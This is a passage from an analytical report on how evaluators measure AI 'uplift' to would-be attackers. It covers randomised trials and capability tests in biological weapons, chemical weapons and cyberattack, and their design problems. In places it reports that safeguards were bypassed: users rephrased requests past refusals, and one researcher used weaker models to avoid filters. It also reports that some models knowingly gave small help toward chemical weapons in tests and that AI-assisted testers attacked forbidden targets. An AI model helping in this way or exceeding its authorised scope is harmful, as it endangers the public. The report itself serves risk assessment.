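Some of the effect of participants knowing their group belongs in the estimate, because an attacker would also know that the model was helping, and the confidence it gives could be part of the danger. A control group's disappointment at missing out does not belong, because attackers outside a trial haven't been assigned to a control group. Comparing effort and dropout between the groups can show whether morale is a problem. In the laboratory trial, 12 people in the control group and 13 in the treated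 group left early or missed too many sessions, and both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so discouragement is unlikely to have had a large effect.

### Models that change or go out of date

A developer can update a model during a trial without telling the researchers. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can ask the developer to keep a fixed version running, but they may then have precise results for a model that few people still use. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of the trial. Their result, published in February 2026, therefore describes access to a changing set of models in the summer of 2025.

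To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, and running another trial only when the prediction is worrying. Making these predictions would require a set of comparable trials, which the nine evaluations they reviewed don't provide.

Users also get better at working with a model after its release, so even a trial of the right model may understate what people will eventually do with it.

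### Finding people without AI

The control group is becoming the hardest part of the design. Hong and colleagues had to block both chatbots and the AI-written summaries in search results. Researchers can still recreate a web without AI in a laboratory, but comparing a model with that baseline doesn't measure how much one more model helps attackers who already have a chatbot.

To measure what a new model adds to existing ones, researchers can give the control group an existing model. The difference between the groups will usually be smaller, so the trial has to be larger. If people succeed 8% of the time with the old model and 10% with the new one, detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 2,530 people per group, more than seven times as many as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Few developers could put 5,000 people through eight weeks in a laboratory. Some of the specialists suggested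 that the field agree on standard sets of tools for control groups, so that different teams' results would at least be comparable. One also recommended studying staggered product launches, in which some customers get a model before others. That could provide thousands of participants cheaply, but it is much better suited to studying ordinary work than misuse, because a company can't assign its customers a task that stands in for an attack, and most real attackers won't report their results.

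## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical attacks are rare, but a single one could kill more people than years of ordinary crime. Researchers can't directly measure how much AI would help someone make such a weapon, because the trial would mean asking volunteers to make one. They rely instead on written plans, computer tests and laboratory work with harmless materials, and they disagree about how well the results apply to a real attack.

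Much of the difficulty for an attacker is physical work that a model can't do, such as growing cells. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, whereas biological threats start from things that occur in nature and need only common laboratory equipment. That leaves skill as one of the main barriers. Much of that skill is hands-on, or tacit, knowledge, such as recognising by eye whether cells are healthy. The central dispute in this field is whether a chatbot can supply this knowledge.

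### Choosing a harmless task

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory set out what a stand-in task for a laboratory trial needs. Above all, it must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, which rules out harmless ingredients that become hazardous if mixed by mistake. It should resemble something the attacker in the threat profile would have to do, using equipment that attacker could plausibly have. It should also have separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and a result that researchers can measure with an instrument.

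The Los Alamos team also wanted a task that hardly anyone could complete without AI, since a model can't add much where most people already succeed. But if the task is too hard, hardly anyone will succeed with the model either. They suggested taking a realistic task and making it harder with a time limit, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples.

### The first trials

The earliest trials measured planning on paper, not laboratory work. In a 2024 exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, a research organisation, small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

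OpenAI's trial the same year had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. In each half, some participants used only the internet and others also used GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, only a large difference would have been.

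In Anthropic's 2025 trial, by contrast, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft the plan. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had basic internet resources, the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute was comparing seven AI companies and listed no such trial by the other six.

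After this result, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave serious help, though it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. It therefore released the model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) These protections include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Models had probably become much more useful in the year between RAND's trial and Anthropic's, but the trials differed in their tasks, time limits and scoring, so the difference between their results does not measure that change.

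### Beginners at a computer

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data for AI companies, and SecureBio ran a larger study with 57 beginners and eight sets of biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes two groups of participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program. Each typically did one longer coding task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks, and those with AI could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025.

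Accuracy was about 5% for beginners with the internet only and just over 17% for those with models, a large effect of roughly three and a half times. The reported figure of 4.16 times as accurate appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), as is its 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The results on written questions come from only ten people, however many questions each of them answered.

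On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI models. Experts without AI had scored 22.2%. Beginners with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert score. These results don't show that beginners with models are as capable as virologists, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than fixing the experiment.

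Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where the internet group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this meant participants had to read for information rather than search for it. If so, models helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. Their analysis of the participants' answers also suggested that people with models corrected major errors much more often, although the estimate of how much more often was very imprecise.

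The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and beginners using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, where beginners with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, but a few participants had found some of its questions in full online, which may have helped. The models' higher scores alone on other tests are a good reason to test the model by itself as well, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

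The study also reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers concluded that safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That slightly overstates the result, because participants were answering test questions, not asking for a weapon, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them. The finding does show that mid-2025 safeguards left a great deal of sensitive biology accessible.

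### Beginners in a laboratory

The Los Alamos team ran its pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. They had to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

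The gap narrowed after a second attempt, by which point four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper implies two successes in the control group in one place and three in another. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so the task looked easier than it would have been for someone working alone.

The pilot is more informative about how a model can fail in a laboratory. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 version didn't do this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies will rarely be large enough for a significance test, so they should focus on recording how AI helps and where it fails.

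Hong and colleagues at the research organisation Active Site ran a large eight-week trial with 153 beginners. Participants had to handle small volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off.

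Few people in either group completed the three central tasks (5.2% with models and 6.6% without). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance, but the difference among people who attended nearly every session was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). Participants with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

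Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered, but it is still the best available summary of how these models affected beginners' lab work. A small benefit is likely and a doubling of the success rate is possible, but a fourfold gain looks very unlikely.

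Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used the leading models of mid-2025. The gap is also a little smaller than it looks. If baseline accuracy is 5%, the computer study's interval corresponds to an increase of about 2.4 to 5.3 times, which slightly overlaps the laboratory interval, whose upper end is 2.6. But the central estimates are 3.5 and 1.4, and they measure different things. Participants in a computer test get credit for each correct answer, while a laboratory task succeeds only if every step works.

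Hong and colleagues suggested that written tests also fail to reflect how beginners use models, because experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which facts are relevant, what to ask next, or whether the answer is wrong. Using the models more didn't solve this, since the participants who used them most were no more successful at growing cells than the others.

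Another possible explanation is that text can't convey hands-on skill. That would fit with the popularity of YouTube, because a video shows how to hold a pipette and what a healthy culture looks like. The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Specialists had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because it depends heavily on sterile technique and visual judgement, but more than half the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA, which requires a lot of planning at a computer, went much worse than expected.

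### Missing skill or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to find out what had gone wrong with the DNA task. They read the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method of joining them. That choice can be made entirely on a computer, and a model ought to be useful for it.

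The original data suggested that nearly everyone had got it right. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as though most had failed for lack of hands-on skill. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted the 65 failures:

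| What happened in the group with models | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces in the last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed at the bench | 17 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%. The original data had implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56).

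In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, and one of their results supports the explanation. Of the 22 steps they tracked, the group with models did worse than the internet group only on the final completion of the DNA task.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. If such a model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because the 29 who got the plan right were presumably more capable than the rest. It also covers only one of the three central tasks. If twice as many people with models had completed all three, the result would have been 8 of 77, against 5 of 76 without models,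 a difference that a trial of this size could not have distinguished from chance.

Hands-on skill still matters on these figures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed at the lab work. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the reanalysis undermines the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse however good the models become. Some of the failures attributed to poor technique were due to bad advice, and AI companies are quickly improving the advice their models give.

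*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples can show that a model is able to give good guidance, but not how often a beginner would get it, recognise it and carry it out. The 2025 trial suggests that this happened rarely with the models of the time. It can't show whether this is still true of current models, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

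### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic assesses whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and whether it could replace scarce specialists in developing new ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. The company treats it as though it had.

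Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with additional filters that block advanced biology, and reserved the biological abilities of Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic's page for a later model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still gives possible misuse in biology as one reason for keeping the two versions separate.

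In September, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a similar result. Anthropic found modest gains in ability but weak original thinking, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch. These conclusions rest heavily on small exercises with people:

| Exercise | Participants | Group without the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, biological attack scenarios | Five teams of three | None described | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account; critical gaps in every plan |
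| Mythos 5, new chemical agents | Ten chemists with doctorates | Three of the ten | Anthropic reported "significant uplift" but no scores |
| Mythos 5, protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1, the same crop problem | Five biologists, each paired with an AI expert | None | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the teams apart |

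Anthropic considered the first crop exercise its strongest evidence that a model might replace specialists. Participants designed a defence, so the exercise was a safe stand-in for difficult biological research. In 16 hours, the teams did work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how far the generalists would have trailed the specialists without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a slightly more capable model, the specialists did better than the generalists. Each side had only two or three teams, so a couple of unusually good biologists could explain either result.

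Anthropic also asked experts to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that it offered optimistic plans, guessed at some figures and backed down when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, so the errors offer some protection against misuse by a beginner but less against misuse by a trained scientist.

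Automated tests add little to this picture. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average of 22%, but earlier models had also beaten the experts easily. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening. The test's grading can pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that might, so a score is weak evidence of what would happen in a laboratory. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not check experimentally whether the model's biological designs would work.

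Comparisons with people who lack the model seem to be getting rarer as the judgements get closer. In April, Anthropic ran an uplift trial of Claude Mythos Preview on writing virology protocols. The Mythos 5 card lists no such trial, and the Mythos 5.1 card describes no group working without the model. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to expand its tests with people, develop new tests for the higher threshold and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most, because Anthropic's finding on new weapons now depends on whether the model speeds up experts or replaces them.

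OpenAI has been similarly cautious. When it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the system as High in biological and chemical capability, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three models in that family, including the smallest. The overview of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, mentions the Critical level only for cyberattack.

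These precautionary ratings make sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and a good trial takes months, but they are less useful for estimating marginal risk. A company that rates a model High because it can't rule out the danger has not measured how much risk the model adds, and the rating doesn't show whether a new model is slightly or much more helpful than the last.

The ratings also increase reliance on the safeguards, which can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For those contractors, trials without filters would have indicated the risk better.

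### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapon doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much an attacker can make and deliver. A model that explains a small-scale procedure may add little risk if the attacker can't scale it up. The public evidence is more limited than for biological weapons, and it consists mainly of plans and expert opinions.

In the Mythos 5 trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Outside experts graded their plans. Most of the uplift was moderate, and participants reported that the model made up for expertise they lacked. Anthropic judged the resulting attack plans plausible on paper but limited by untested physics and by problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. It published neither group's scores, so readers can't calculate the size of the effect. With only three controls, one unusually weak chemist could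 have changed it considerably.

In separate tests of Mythos 5, specialists rated its help with chemistry at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the median rating for biology. They also found arithmetic mistakes, estimates that changed when they asked again, and invented numbers that the model presented as confidently as real ones. Such errors could ruin an attacker's work, although an expert could correct many of them. Opinions of Mythos 5.1 varied even more. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0 out of 4. The help a chemist gets may depend greatly on who is asking and for what purpose, and an average of these ratings would hide that.

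Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer in certain tests. This willingness to help is evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the help would have got anyone closer to a weapon than a search engine would.

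### Users who are already scientists

Most of the large trials have studied beginners, but the possible misuse that Anthropic has found in biology involved working scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people got around the company's controls to use Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could also lead to vaccines or treatments, so it is hard to tell whether these cases were misuse.

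One researcher spent weeks using Claude for early planning of experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked the sensitive requests on stronger models, so the researcher did all the work on Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning, and that a stronger model would have helped much more. It based this estimate on reading the conversations and did not observe what the researcher would have done without the models.

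Someone with years of training needs little of the basic instruction that beginners sought in the Active Site trial, and can more easily notice when a model is wrong. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about how much a model would help such a person. A comparison of trained biologists with and without a current model, on safe but difficult laboratory work, would be more relevant than another trial with beginners.

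## Cyberattack

Researchers can ask volunteers to break into a computer, whereas they can't ask them to make a biological weapon. A practice network can run the same software as a real company's, and attacking it harms nobody as long as the testers keep it isolated. The test can therefore come very close to the technical part of a real attack, but it leaves out other parts of the crime, such as choosing a victim or collecting a ransom without getting caught.

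Cyberattacks are also frequent enough that assessors can use recorded losses as a baseline, as in the earlier example of a model that automates a fifth of an attacker's work. It is harder to establish what attackers can already do with ordinary software.

### Attackers already have good tools

Attackers can already use vulnerability scanners that look for known weaknesses across a network and automated bug finders that feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Ready-made attack kits let people exploit flaws they could not have found themselves. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) therefore counts a threat as marginal only if AI introduces it or amplifies it beyond traditional methods of attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also cautioned that existing tools may be more useful to attackers than a model.

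Few evaluations compare a model with such tools. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes one that did, by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep tested how well systems detect one common flaw in websites, using a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% and 28% in two configurations, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. Someone who already had Semgrep's system would gain little by switching to GLM-5.2 for this task. Semgrep has an interest in that result, and the test covered only one kind of flaw.

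Developers sometimes define a threshold by comparison with existing tools, then run tests that don't make that comparison. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) evaluates whether the model lets a non-expert find and exploit valuable flaws "beyond what is possible with existing public tools and research". But its automated knowledge tests compare Nova 2.0 Lite with the previous generation of models, so they measure progress in capability rather than uplift over existing tools such as vulnerability scanners.

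### Puzzles, known flaws and practice networks

The simplest tests are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text in a flawed program or server, and the model solves the puzzle by retrieving it. Marking is automatic, but every puzzle has a solution, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses a set of 285 difficult puzzles.

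Tests on real code avoid some of this artificiality. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version together with the patch (the update that fixed it) and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test therefore shows how useful a model might be to an attacker between the release of a patch and its installation, but not whether the model could have found the flaws itself.

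Simulated company networks test whether a model can link many steps together. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The scores below come from three government assessments: CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI being Britain's AI Security Institute.

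| Model | Weights | Puzzles solved | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% (estimated from a sample) | Not given | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39% | 21–24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Not given | 32% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48% | 38% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 71% | 41% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 66% | 57% | Not given |

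All these scores measure capability. Nobody in the tests worked with the model, and nobody tried the same tasks with conventional tools.

The average scores also don't show how often a model gains full control of its target, which matters to an attacker. Kimi K3's ExploitBench score was more than half that of Mythos Preview, but it did not gain full control on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. The benchmark awards points for partial progress, which may be worth nothing to a criminal.

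In The Last Ones, a practice network, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directed it and gave it initial access. An attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeds, but somebody at a real company might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out. The practice network has no defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there deliberately.

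Models are also becoming too capable for these tests. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and that without a limit on how much text models can process, they succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length they can handle.

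### What a downloadable model adds

GLM-5.2's marginal risk depends on what attackers could have used instead. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and CAISI ran its capability tests on the closed models with filters and other external safeguards switched off, so attackers never had the versions it tested. GLM-5.2 may therefore add risk even though it seems to add nothing next to Mythos Preview. For an attacker who wanted a model that nobody could monitor or withdraw, the alternative was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which GLM-5.2 beat by about seven percentage points on the puzzles. Kimi K3 then got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in The Last Ones, and its developer planned to release the weights just six weeks after Z.ai had released GLM-5.2's.

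AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

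The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cheaper model saves less money if it needs many more attempts, but on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Safeguards did little to reduce these abilities. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten technical tasks that involved building attacks without a stated malicious purpose. Such tasks are hard to police because professionals who test systems with the owners' permission request them every day. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals.

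### People with and without a model

Meta ran an early uplift trial in 2024 as part of CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests for its Llama 3 models. Sixty-two employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, attempted one hacking challenge with the internet alone and then a similar one with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither half showed significant uplift from the model. However, everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness could have distorted the comparison.

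RAND ran a larger randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 people attempted three chains of attack, about half of them with leading chatbots of 2025 and the rest without AI. Most of the estimates of uplift were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

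Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. The latter would be an example of a model lowering the motivational barriers discussed earlier. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up messages to get past it.

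The result was outdated almost immediately. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The chatbots in the trial had only answered questions, but Claude Code can run programs, see the results and try again. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no security knowledge. A person intervened only when a program got stuck.

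That test measured capability and had no new participants, but it is better evidence of uplift than most capability tests because RAND already knew how people had performed on the same challenges. Novices and technical users had mostly failed the harder ones when given eight hours and a chatbot. Now anyone able to install Claude Code could probably solve them. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Since AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks, people could probably download a model with similar ability by June.

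The trial in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest comparison with existing tools. It matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours and identical practice networks and machines, with standard attack software installed on the machines.

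| Result | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Made at least one attempt on a forbidden target | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

People with the model were about 4.3 times as likely to reach the internal network. The 95% interval for that ratio, calculated without accounting for the pairing, is roughly 1.5 to 13, so the effect is almost certainly real but its size is very uncertain. The best individual score, 158, came from someone without the model.

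Yu and colleagues also let the model attack the network alone, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got past the outer network. For a criminal who wants to lock a company's files, getting inside matters more than finding many minor weaknesses, so on this evidence a person using the model was the most dangerous. But the model had only one attempt alone, and more attempts might have changed that.

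The attempts on forbidden targets are a serious problem for professionals, who may attack only what the owner has agreed to. They are less relevant to criminals, who attack without permission anyway. The trial's baseline is also becoming unrealistic. In the same researchers' survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 95% had used AI tools for this work during the previous year, so the control group was probably working without tools that many of its members normally use.

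*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with ten professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. ARTEMIS, a system that coordinates several AI agents, ranked second overall. It submitted 11 findings, of which 82% were valid. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version that came second may have cost a different amount.

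This study compared AI's capability with human skill and did not measure how much AI improves a person's work. It also showed that a developer who tests only on hacking puzzles can miss most of what better software around a model could add. GPT-5 solved 49% of one set of puzzles when it ran in ARTEMIS and 46% in a simpler system, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 beat half the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but came last in the simpler system.

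### Defenders use the same models

A model that finds a software flaw may help a criminal exploit it or help the software's maker fix it. Every test described so far leaves out the benefit to the maker, and counting only the criminal's gain would overstate the marginal risk. Whether the model helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders fix the flaws it finds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day attackers break into 1% of the servers that are still vulnerable, and owners repair another 20%. For every server that attackers reach in time, owners save 20, so about 5% end up compromised. With an attack rate *a* and a repair rate *r*, the share is

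a / (a + r) = 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8%.

If a model makes attackers four times as fast and repair speed doesn't change, the share rises to 4/24, or about 17%. If owners also repair twice as fast, the share is 4/44, or 9%. They would have to repair four times as fast to bring it back to 4.8%. For servers that nobody maintains, *r* is zero, and attackers eventually reach all of them even if other owners repair theirs faster.

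Finding flaws faster increases *r* only if people can also write, test and install patches faster. Otherwise, the model mostly adds to the list of unpatched flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif built working attacks with the help of AI. Two of the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, had been in the language for more than a decade and allowed an outsider to run programs on a server without logging in.

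The researchers reported the flaws privately so that PHP's maintainers could prepare a fix before attackers learned of them. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that word got out early, and the maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. Several security companies had already seen attempts to use the flaws by that date, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*.

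Defenders responded quickly. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Cisco, Fortinet, Red Hat and other suppliers published advice within a day or so, security firms released ways to detect attacks, and governments urged immediate patching. On the day of the patches, the security firm WatchTowr reported active attempts to exploit both flaws, but Alspach noted that the firm had not established how many organisations the attackers had broken into. Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacked websites.

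OffSeq, a site that compiles reports of software flaws, lists compromised devices made by Palo Alto Networks and millions of servers still vulnerable after the patches. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers also found a further PHP flaw, which the maintainers left for a later, routine update.

In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's view that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That account benefits OpenAI, but it fits the known sequence of events. It is harder to tell whether AI lowered the risk overall, because that depends on what would have happened without the audits.

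Suppose, using invented figures, that the rushed repair and the attacks around it cost $1 billion, and that criminals would have caused $50 billion in damage if they had discovered the flaws first. The audits then reduced expected losses if criminals had more than a 2% chance of finding the flaws first. Without AI, that chance might have been lower, since the flaws had survived for over a decade and experts had failed to exploit the bugs in 2024. In 2026, when criminals could use similar models, it was probably much higher. The audits could therefore look harmful if the baseline is a world without AI, and very valuable if the baseline includes the tools attackers actually had.

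### Do agents change the balance?

General-purpose security tools have arguably mostly helped defenders. A software maker can run a bug finder before releasing a product, has the source code to work from, and can protect every user with one fix. An outsider with the same tool usually starts later and knows less. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws.

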